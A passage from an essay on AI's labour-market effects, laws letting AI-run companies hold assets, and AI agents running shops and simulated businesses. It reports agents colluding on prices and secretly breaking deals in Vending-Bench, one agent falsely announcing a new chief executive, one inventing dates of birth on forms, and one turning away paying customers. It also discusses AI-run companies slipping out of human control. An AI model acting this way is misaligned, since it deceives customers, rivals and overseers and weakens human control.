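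Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other ways. The table shows how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. It uses a slightly different sample of firms, with records going back to 2018. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

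| What the comparison allows for | Gap in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8.0 | −3 to 19 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains little. The gap remains when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded, so it is not just the result of a slump in the technology industry. Education is the most serious alternative explanation, because the gap is half as large, and could be zero, among occupations with similar shares of graduates.

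This has two possible explanations. Something other than AI may have weakened the job market for graduates in general. Or AI may be especially good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. A similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree supports the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

Timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. Iscenko and Millet, cited by Brookings, found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, and ChatGPT only came out at the end of November that year. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the Stanford researchers reply that exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. The later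 decline took them below that position and continued long after interest rates peaked. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused it, and they acknowledge that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

Other studies are divided on the cause. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and the UK. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged staff to use AI. This is a strong objection to the view that AI caused the cuts, because firms that encourage AI use should then cut more beginners. The objection is weaker if employees use AI whether or not their employer encourages them.

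### What happened to new graduates

If firms hire fewer beginners, graduates might become unemployed or take other jobs. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for a rise in unemployment in the Current Population Survey up to August 2026. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 is always highest from June to August, so they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers. They found no jump, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raises the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it didn't change the result.

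In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) found signs of the second outcome. They rated each university subject's exposure by the jobs its graduates usually took, then followed later graduates' employment and earnings in Census Bureau records. The Bureau's September version reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for graduates from the most exposed subjects. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying industries.

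A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, so Fairlie and Wu's measure wouldn't show that the graduate has lost a good deal of income. But the shift into such jobs can't be very large overall. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't need a degree has risen only slightly in three years. That share was higher as recently as 2017.

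AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start an office career, though nobody has yet separated its effect from the other changes affecting graduates. This is a real loss for those young people, but it is far from mass unemployment.

### Pay and the labour share

Pay growth has slowed. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the August Jobs Report*, calculates that average hourly pay was rising at over 4% a year through most of 2023 and 2024, but at only 3.1% by August 2026. The rate was 3.0% in November. Baker thinks pay growth should not slow in a strong labour market, so demand for workers may be weak despite low unemployment.

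Weak demand for workers could come from AI or from general caution among businesses. If AI were responsible, output per worker should be rising unusually fast, because firms would be producing more with fewer people. Baker saw little evidence of such a rise in August.

One study, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), does connect slower pay growth with AI. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 for the investment firm Apollo. In occupations that use AI heavily, real wage growth fell 6.7% after 2023, but there was no detectable change in employment. The effect was largest for service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and absent for top earners.

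That pattern is odd if AI is the cause, since AI systems are best at work on a computer. Low-paid workers also received unusually large pay rises just after the pandemic, which is another obvious explanation for a slowdown after 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the reverse for young workers, whose employment fell while their base pay hardly changed. The two studies cover different people and could both be right, but together they don't clearly show how AI affects pay.

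The labour share is at a record low, which makes it the most visible sign. It is also the hardest to attribute to AI, because capital's largest recent gain came before today's AI tools existed. A better test would be whether the labour share is now falling fastest in the industries that use AI most.

### Why AI can do work before it removes jobs

Most of the figures so far show how firms have responded to AI, which may differ greatly from what AI can already do. One reason is that using AI at work is much easier than relying on it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of US workers use AI. Yet McCrory says Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation on the Labor Department's list. As long as somebody has to do the remaining tasks, a firm can cut jobs only by combining the remaining tasks from several jobs into fewer jobs.

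Firms also have to reorganise before faster work on one task increases what they sell. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

Those numbers make sense if writing code was only part of the job. Suppose coding used to take 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while nothing else changed. Coding would then take 13% of the old total and everything else 64%, so each release would take 77% as long as before and a team could produce 30% more. To raise output further, the firm would have to speed up testing, reviewing and deciding what to build. It could instead keep output the same and employ 23% fewer people, but only if customers didn't want the extra software.

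The economist Jason Furman, who chaired the White House's Council of Economic Advisers when it had about 35 staff, estimates that ten people with AI could now do much of its analytical work. He wasn't proposing to cut the staff, and he considers meetings and persuasion much less exposed to AI than analysis. Another economist, Casey Mulligan, built AI tools in two federal offices and said they helped increase demand for economists, which can happen if people ask for more analysis when it costs less.

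Liability also gives firms a reason to keep people. If an accountant approves false accounts, the client can sue and the profession can discipline her. A firm that lets software approve them is still responsible for the mistake, but can't cite an accountant's judgement in its defence. The political writer Richard Hanania adds some less respectable motives: a manager may want someone to share the blame, enjoy bossing people around, or want to avoid the guilt of dismissing them. These motives are hard to measure, but acting on them costs the firm money, so they should weaken when money is short.

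### Why the losses may wait for a recession

Much of the job loss from past automation happened in recessions. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an analysis by the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs of decades of data on routine workers such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators. Their share of employment was stable while the economy grew, then dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and didn't recover afterwards. Briggs also found that in 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose.

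A likely reason is that reorganising is expensive and unpleasant, and a profitable firm can put it off. When sales drop, the firm has to cut costs, and when they recover, it may find it can manage without replacing the workers it laid off.

Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of US workers, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. In June, he estimated the number of displaced workers at 15 million over a decade. He assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%, which is modest compared with the full automation that Trammell and Patel consider. His estimate also depends on how closely AI resembles earlier technology. In 2025, Goldman used the same productivity assumption and gave a central estimate of 6% to 7%, with a range of 3% to 14%.

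Whether 15 million displaced workers would mean mass unemployment depends mostly on how quickly they lost their jobs and how long they took to find new ones. The table compares two invented cases.

| | Over ten years, six months out of work each | Over two years, a year out of work each |
|---|---|---|
| Workers displaced per month | 125,000 | 625,000 |
| Compared with current layoffs | 8% | 39% |
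| Extra people unemployed at one time | 750,000 | 7.5 million |
| Rise in the unemployment rate | 0.4 points | 4.3 points |

In the first case, hardly anyone would notice a change in the national figures. In the second, unemployment would rise from 4% to over 8% before counting the recession's ordinary job losses, and those could easily push it past the 10% peak that followed the 2008 crisis. It would still have to stay high for longer than it did after 2008 to count as mass unemployment.

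Low unemployment in a growing economy is therefore weak evidence that AI will do little harm in the next downturn. That downturn may not come soon, since Goldman expects the US economy to grow by 2.4% in 2027 and doesn't forecast a recession. When it does come, the rise in unemployment alone won't show how much is due to AI. The recovery will be more informative, because firms that cut jobs only because they lacked customers would start hiring for the same jobs again.

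## Whether the law lets AI systems hold assets

AI systems can do a great deal of paid work, but they can't own any of the proceeds because the law treats them as property. Only people and certain organisations, mainly companies, have legal personhood, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. If a customer doesn't pay for an AI agent's work, the person or company the agent works for has to sue. In Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026), Daniel Vítolo, a former head of Argentina's company inspectorate, says that AI is "not yet" a subject of law there. AI isn't a subject of law in the United States either.

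An AI system that cannot legally own assets could still control them through a company. A company can own almost anything, but people normally make its decisions, and an AI system could make them instead. How much control the system could have depends on whether the law requires the company to have a human owner, a human manager, or at least a human who is liable for the damage the company does.

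### Companies without members

In 2014, the American law professor Shawn Bayern set out the method behind the ownerless company that Fagan describes. The method uses a limited liability company (LLC) because US law lets an LLC's owners, called members, write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement.

If Ruth, the investor from the earlier example, gave such a company her $20 million, bound it to follow her trading software and then resigned as its only member, the company would still be a legal person. The software would not be, but under the agreement nobody would have the power to overrule it.

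The main obstacle is that LLC laws generally aren't written for companies that continue without members. Under the uniform act that many states have used as a model, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can change this rule. As a fallback, he suggests making two LLCs each other's only member, so that neither is ever without one.

A court might accept neither solution. An operating agreement is a contract among members, and it isn't clear who could enforce it once there are none. Someone would also have a strong reason to go to court. Ruth's heirs might want the $20 million back, or the tax authorities might argue that she never really gave it up.

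*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) cites a 2023 essay in *Science*, which Nay co-wrote, arguing that the laws of several states contain no clear obstacle to a company that an AI agent runs without any person in charge. That is a much weaker claim than saying the law allows such a company, and no court appears to have ruled on one. A bank or landlord will want to know who can sign for the company before dealing with it, and the lack of a clear obstacle does little to answer that.

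Parts of the idea are already in use. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) runs on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out agreed rules automatically. Pollio (2026), in *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create 'non-human companies'*, reports that Wyoming passed a law for DAOs in 2021 and that the Marshall Islands recognised them in 2022. A DAO normally has members, who hold its tokens and can vote, but a "foundation company" in the Cayman Islands can exist without members as long as somebody supervises it. Charitable foundations have no owners either. The law has therefore long allowed organisations that nobody owns, provided that identifiable people run them, whereas Bayern's company would have neither owners nor managers.

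### Argentina's bill

On 29 May 2026, Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace Argentina's 1972 companies law. Part of the bill covers what the government calls non-human corporations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, describes these as entities run by AI agents or robots that can sign contracts and hold assets, with or without human shareholders. According to El Cronista, current Argentine law does not provide for a company without persons behind it, whether human beings or other companies represented by humans.

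Article 14 of Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026) defines an "automated company" as a company of any ordinary type that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no staff for its normal operations. The company must declare this in its statute and include the word *Automatizada* in its name. If its systems cause damage, it pays out of its own assets.

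This would not make any AI system a legal person, since the legal person is the company. Article 1 also says that a company exists when "one or more persons" undertake to contribute to it, which is hard to reconcile with optional shareholders. But those persons can themselves be companies, and a single-member company can be the only member of another, so the nearest human owner could be several companies away.

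Under other articles of the draft, members could ask to see the company's books, a right the statute could regulate but not remove. The draft also forbids front men and makes them liable without limit, which would discourage people from posing as the owner of a company that an AI system ran for itself. But the statute could direct profits to any purpose. An automated company might spend everything it earned on more computing power, although the draft still defines a company as meant to benefit its members, directly or indirectly.

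The bill's most autonomous form is a kind of DAO. Stanciuc reports that even this form needs a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The promoter's liability ends once the company is properly registered. If the software lost customers' money a year later, the customers could claim against the company's assets, but against its human administrator only if that person had acted deliberately, abused their powers or broken the rules.

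### The dispute over the bill

Milei's case is mainly economic. In the Financial Times, he said he wanted to attract AI firms to Argentina by deregulating AI, cutting taxes and letting machines manage companies, according to Jaureguy's *Milei permitirá que "corporaciones no humanas" sean dirigidas por IA* (2026). He promised to spare AI "the deadly hand of premature and poorly understood regulation", as quoted in The News International's *Argentina moves to legalize AI-run ‘non-human corporations’ in world-first proposal* (2026). Ybarra's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026) reports that Milei's deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, told senators there was no reason to think AI-run companies would be less safe than others. At the same hearing, the current head of the company inspectorate said the reform would not change the rules on civil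 and criminal liability, according to Senado de la Nación's *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*.

The attorney Pablo Serdán told Pollio that existing liability rules would not work well for these companies. If an automated company with $1 million causes $50 million of damage, its victims bear the other $49 million. A court can bar a human director from running companies or, in serious cases, imprison the director, but it can do neither to an algorithm. Victims would also need a court order to examine the code that harmed them.

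The complaint about the $49 million applies to every company with limited liability, including those run entirely by people. The draft also partly addresses it. A court could hold members or controllers liable if somebody used the company to break the law or to frustrate other people's rights, even if the victims could not prove intent to defraud. Serdán's point about punishment is stronger. Directors are careful partly because they have careers and freedom to lose, and a company without human directors would lack that restraint unless somebody else provided it. *Noticias del día* (2026), from the legal newspaper Diario Judicial, describes a related difficulty in deciding what a company intended, and how to prove it, when no human operates it.

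*Para jugar el Mundial Tech, necesitamos reglas de juego* (Beato, 2026) notes that Milei and the historian Yuval Noah Harari have exchanged views on legal personhood for AI agents. Harari has warned since at least 2024 that AI would change what it means for a company to be a legal person. Until now, corporate personhood has been a convenient fiction, because human executives decide what the company buys and whom it sues. An AI system could make those decisions itself, become very rich, and use the money to influence politics. This objection is about power, so it would still apply if an AI-run company paid for all the damage it caused. *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that experts interviewed by the news agency EFE also warned that Argentina could become a "laboratory of artificial impunity".

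Vítolo thinks both sides exaggerate and that there is less to the bill than media coverage suggests. He would give AI legal personhood so that the state could regulate it, which is the opposite of Milei's reason.

On 20 August, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the government would now amend the bill so that a human or legal person must always be responsible for an automated company. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, said that the company's board would need at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. El Día concludes that this rules out a company with no human involvement. Whether it does depends on the final wording, because a "legal person" can be another company. If one automated company could be the responsible party for another, the nearest human might again be several companies removed. Bullrich also spoke of "physical"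 people being responsible, and an amendment that required this would close the gap.

The bill was then still in a Senate committee. The latest reports, from the end of September, still describe it as a bill, including *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”* (Culshaw, 2026). A separate proposal in the lower house, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* (Cámara de Diputados), also covers automated companies and DAOs, but provides for human responsibility and the identification of their real owners.

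### Delaware's proposal

Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, is planning a more cautious experiment. Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay, who runs the AI compliance software firm Norm Ai, have proposed an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. It would be a separate legal entity with an AI agent managing its daily affairs. At the agent's direction, it could own and sell property, take on debts, and sue or be sued in its own name.

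Each AIC would have a single member, either a person or an organisation, who would have to keep it adequately funded. The member would be liable for its debts only if they failed to fund it or used it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. The AIC would have to log its activities and tell everyone it dealt with that it was a test entity without state endorsement.

AICs would exist only within a supervised trial, known as a regulatory sandbox. A committee including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court would decide which AICs to admit. Officials could suspend an AIC, withdraw its authorisation, or ask a court to dissolve it. AICs could not engage in banking. The programme would end after 30 months.

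Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, reports that legislators are likely to receive the bill in 2027. If the trial began in July of that year, it would end in January 2030. Those 30 months would give an AIC little time to accumulate wealth. Even at a return of 20% a year, $1 million would grow to only about $1.6 million.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that companies will let AI agents do business whatever the law says. They expect this business to move offshore, to anonymous systems that no court can reach, if the US offers no accountable way to do it. A legal entity would at least give victims somebody to sue. The chair of the committee that studied the plan makes a similar point, and says that the bank Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to its stock trading platforms.

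This is a good argument for making AI agents traceable, but not for giving their owners a new form of protection. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who led the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware that owners would join for the chance to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield. But Ruth could already get a shield by forming an ordinary LLC, remaining its member, and letting an agent run it. An AIC would mainly offer her certainty that the agent's decisions bound the company, along with possible exemptions from state regulations. In return, she would have to accept a log, disclosures and funding rules. Careful owners might find this worthwhile, but the owners the state most needs to watch could choose not to join.

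The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the plan's public advocates are the official who would help run it and the founder of the firm developing it. The state also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the committee that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit" to that income. These interests are a reason to want independent people to judge the results before Delaware makes AICs permanent, but they don't make the trial a bad idea.

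### State bans on AI personhood

Several US states have gone in the other direction, at least on paper.

| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Says that AI, along with environmental elements, animals and objects, "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Excludes AI, environmental elements, animals and objects from the legal definition of a "person" |
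| Utah | 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, and in a list of other things that includes land, plants and the weather |

The lists suggest that legislators were at least as worried about campaigns to give rights to rivers and animals as about AI. All three laws would block Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property in their own names. The laws would do much less to stop an AI system from directing a company, because the company is the legal person and none of them takes that status away.

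A Delaware AIC that did business in Utah would be a difficult case. Its lawyers could argue that Utah was only recognising a company from another state, as it routinely does. An opponent could reply that an entity whose every act comes from an AI agent amounts to AI personhood. The first argument seems more likely to succeed, since the AIC would remain the same legal person if its member replaced the agent.

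To stop AI systems from holding assets through companies, a state would have to regulate who may own and manage a company. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors or managers. Even such a ban might not cover a human manager who approves whatever the software recommends.

### Who pays when an AI-run company causes harm

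Limited liability encourages people to invest because they can lose only what they put in. But it also means that victims bear the cost of any harm a company can't pay for. In Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that this would be a bigger problem with AI, partly because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them.

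Suppose an owner has 100 AI agents, each with a 1% chance a year of causing an accident that does $1 million of damage. The owner has $2 million of capital and can divide it among any number of companies.

| | Most that one company can pay | Owner's average bill per year | Yearly saving from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company with 100 agents | $2 million | $898,000 | $414,000 |
| 20 companies with five agents each | $100,000 | $98,000 | $49,000 |
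| 100 companies with one agent each | $20,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

The agents cause an average of $1 million of damage a year in every case. But if a safety measure costing $100,000 a year would halve the risk, only the owner with a single company has a financial reason to buy it. Requiring each company to hold capital in proportion to its size would not help, since the total is the same in all three rows. Banning companies with only one agent would not help much either, because Zucca finds that entities of just a few units keep most of the protection.

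People can split up ordinary businesses too, but each new company usually needs directors, accounts and staff. If software can do all that work, splitting costs almost nothing. In the example, the owner saves about $878,000 a year, or 44% of the capital, by pushing losses onto strangers. AI-run companies could therefore grow faster than others without investing any better. The gain would go to the human owner if there was one, and would otherwise stay with the company.

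Zucca also worries that many entities would run on the same model, so one flaw could affect all of them at once. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of an accident in a given year, there will be about ten accidents a year, and an insurance fund that can pay for 20 will almost never run out. If the companies instead share a model with a hidden flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing in any year, the average is still ten accidents a year, but there are none in most years and 1,000 in the year when the flaw appears. The fund would then cover 2% of the damage.

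Stricter capital rules might not solve this. One standard in insurance regulation requires firms to be able to survive 99.5% of years. A shared flaw with a 0.4% chance of appearing each year can fall entirely within the 0.5% of years the standard doesn't cover. A firm can then meet the standard without holding any capital against the flaw, so preventing it wouldn't reduce the capital the firm must hold.

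The developer is in the best position to fix a flaw in its model but, under current rules, bears only a small part of the resulting harm. Zucca compares the developer to a bank that makes loans and sells them on to investors. Regulators require such a bank to keep at least 5% of the risk, partly so that it has a reason to lend carefully. If 1,000 companies with $20,000 each caused $1 billion of damage, they could pay $20 million between them, and a developer responsible for 5% of the remaining $980 million would pay $49 million. Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of the $980 million, or the full $1 billion if nobody can observe how much work it puts into safety.

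Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could work if the law combined the liabilities of all entities under common control, made developers pay for defects in their models, and required developers to hold capital for this purpose. The first measure would be hard to apply to Bayern's companies because they have no members. A hundred of them would have no common owner, so a court would have to decide whether running the same software amounts to common control. Delaware's committee could deal with splitting more easily by refusing to admit a hundred AICs with the same member. But Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez don't propose to make developers liable, and a trial with a few closely watched AICs may be too small to reveal a flaw that appears once in 250 years.

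### Title, control and benefit under each set of rules

The table separates what an AI system could have from what its company or owner would have. It assumes that an agent does the daily work in every case.

| Rules | Who has title | Who has control | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law, with or without a state ban | The owner of the AI system or the company that uses it | The owner, as long as they can overrule the agent | The owner |
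| An LLC without members, if courts accept it | The company | The AI system | Whoever or whatever the operating agreement names |
| Argentina's automated company, as first drafted | The company | The AI system from day to day, with members keeping their rights | The members, or another purpose in the statute |
| The same company after the August change | The company | The AI system from day to day, under a responsible person or firm | As above |
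| Delaware's AIC | The company | The AI system from day to day, with officials able to shut the company down | The member |

None of these rules would let an AI system hold title in its own name. This may protect people less than it seems to, because an AI system that directs a company can buy, sell and sue in the company's name. But if it lost that position, it would have no claim to the company's assets, whereas a human shareholder who lost a board seat would still own their shares.

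Only the LLC without members would give an AI system full control by design. Under the other arrangements, control depends on whether a person can overrule the system. A responsible person on an Argentine board would have real power if they could stop a payment, but very little if they only signed the annual accounts. An AIC member's control depends more on whether they could overrule its agent than on the funding rules, but Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez don't say whether they could.

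An AI system could benefit only indirectly, if its company spent money on things that served the system's goals, such as computing power. The single member of a Delaware company would have reason to object, because the spending could reduce their dividends. A company without members would have nobody in that position, so the spending could continue until a creditor, a tax inspector or a court intervened.

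## Whether AI agents earn and keep money in practice

An AI agent that runs a company can build up wealth only if the company earns more than it spends, including the expense of running the agent. Most agents that have tried this in public with real money have made a loss, and they were spending from accounts that people had set up for them.

### A shop in an office

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the agent's instructions, which stated that it owned the shop, had to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message.

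The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Claudius also sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them and offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all its customers. When an employee pointed this out, it said it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests, and thinks better tools would have prevented many of the mistakes.

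Newer models with better tools performed better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which covers the second phase, reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the end of that year, when there were shops in three cities. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive. That agent cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

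These profits still depended on a lot of human help. People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals, including a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, a type of contract that US law has banned since 1958. Claudius couldn't pay suppliers itself, because Anthropic wanted a person to check every purchase. When Claudius wrongly announced that staff had elected a colleague as its chief executive, the people overseeing the project overruled it and gave the job back to the agent they had chosen.

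### Profits in simulation

Agents make much more money in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs the business for a simulated year and negotiates with suppliers who may try to take advantage of it. Futurism reports that in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average across five runs, while Gemini 3 Pro ended with just under $5,500.

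In another version, several agents run competing vending machines and can email each other. Claude Opus 5 finished one such contest with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it got there partly by signing price-fixing agreements while secretly lowering its own prices, and that it broke 11 agreements in all. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5's plan to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Andon's other business simulations, the same model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

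Some of these profits would be hard to repeat outside a simulation. Price-fixing is illegal, and real suppliers may stop dealing with a firm that keeps breaking its promises. A simulated vending machine also comes with customers, whereas a new business has to find them.

### A shop and a café open to the public

Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by an agent called Luna, has mainly had difficulty finding customers. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Andon's two founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit. The shop opened in April. By September the balance had fallen to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter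 visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers.

The true loss may be larger than $40,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which leaves $2,500 for wages, stock and computing. Either sales covered nearly all of those other costs, which seems unlikely in an empty shop, or Andon Labs paid some of the bills from another account.

A café in Stockholm had a more promising start. Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona the lease, a budget and full authority over operations, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave an enthusiastic account of the first weeks. Six months later, Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days, the cost of running Mona matched or exceeded the café's revenue. The early customers may have come mostly to see a café run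 by AI, which is a reason to distrust results from the first few weeks of such a business.

The founders signed the lease for Andon Market and supplied the money. Luna told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market," and the shop's website calls it "AI-owned", but these statements do not establish ownership. The rent over three years totals $270,000, nearly three times what the founders gave Luna, and the landlord cannot claim any shortfall from software. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

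Luna's authority as a manager is also limited. Luna issued several warnings to a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, then recommended dismissal. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. One clerk called Luna a "decent manager" but said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

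### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Luna and Mona have to run businesses that depend on people visiting a building. Andon Labs' newest test lets agents choose their own business and sell online, which should suit them better. In late November 2026, three leading models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. The agents could not send unsolicited sales messages, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

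All 15 businesses lost money. The table combines Faisal's revenue figures with the results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The losses add up to $2,742, about 18% of the starting capital, excluding the cost of running the models. Astra came first mainly because it spent little, though an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Astra also turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly.

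Fable's result is more informative because it found things that people would pay for, such as funeral programmes printed and supplied the same day. It lost money because of the cost of advertising. Its five businesses took in $698 and spent about $1,711, a loss of $1,013. They spent about $156 for each sale, while the average sale brought in $63. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, nearly enough to cover its spending, although serving more customers would have cost a little extra.

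This gap is much smaller than the losses suggest, and few human founders make a profit in their first three days either. Andon Labs concludes that AI models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The test covered only five businesses per model, some of which sold Christmas products, so it can't measure how close the models are.

The agents also ran into forms designed for people. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. When sign-up forms asked for a date of birth, Neon twice made one up, while Fable refused because the answer would have been false. An agent that won't lie may therefore need a person's help to open an account, even if it can do everything else alone.

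### Company accounts and the agent Manfred

The boldest claim about an agent with its own money concerns Manfred, built by the developer Justice Conder. In May 2026, Conder's project ClawBank announced that Manfred had set up its own company (Tradebytes, 2026). Claw Times, which is enthusiastic about the project, says that Manfred applied online for a US tax number, opened an insured bank account, and created a wallet for more than 30 cryptocurrencies, without anyone telling it what to do next.

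The evidence for this is mostly Conder's own emailed statement to the news site CoinDesk. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* therefore reports the story as a claim. An agent could plausibly have filled in the forms, since this is easier than much of what agents now do. But filling in a form doesn't make the agent the owner of whatever the form creates, and a tax number only identifies a business to the tax authorities.

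According to JBizNews, Manfred's manifesto mentioned a bank account before the agent had registered a company in Ohio. AI systems can't own assets in their own name, so if Manfred had access to an account at that point, it must have belonged to a person or another company.

Banks normally check who is behind a business. Under the terms of Increase (2026), a US provider of banking services, business accounts are subject to checks on the customer's identity and the business's ultimate owners. In Meow's *How to Open a Business Bank Account with an AI Agent*, the user connects Claude to Meow through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools, and Claude guides the user through the application. The user still has to supply the company's formation documents, and an ordinary bank holds the money. Neither firm is known to have handled Manfred's account, but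 their requirements show why an agent that can operate a bank account usually has a person behind it.

It is unclear who could withdraw Manfred's money, and different people may control the bank account and the wallet. A bank follows instructions from the people its records list as authorised to act for the company. If Conder is one of them, he can empty the account whatever Manfred does. The bank can also freeze the account if a court orders it to.

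The wallet is "self-custodial", which means no bank or exchange holds the currency. Anyone who has the wallet's secret key can spend the currency. If the key is stored on a computer that Conder controls, he can copy it and move the money himself. Manfred would have sole control only if nobody else could get the key from the agent or the machine it runs on. Even then, Conder could stop Manfred from spending anything by shutting it down, though he might lose the money too.

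There was also little sign of earnings to withdraw. At the time of the announcement, Conder said that Manfred's cryptocurrency trading would start later that month. Manfred's bank account depends on a bank's permission, although Manfred wrote on social media, "I do not need permission to exist."

### Payments between agents

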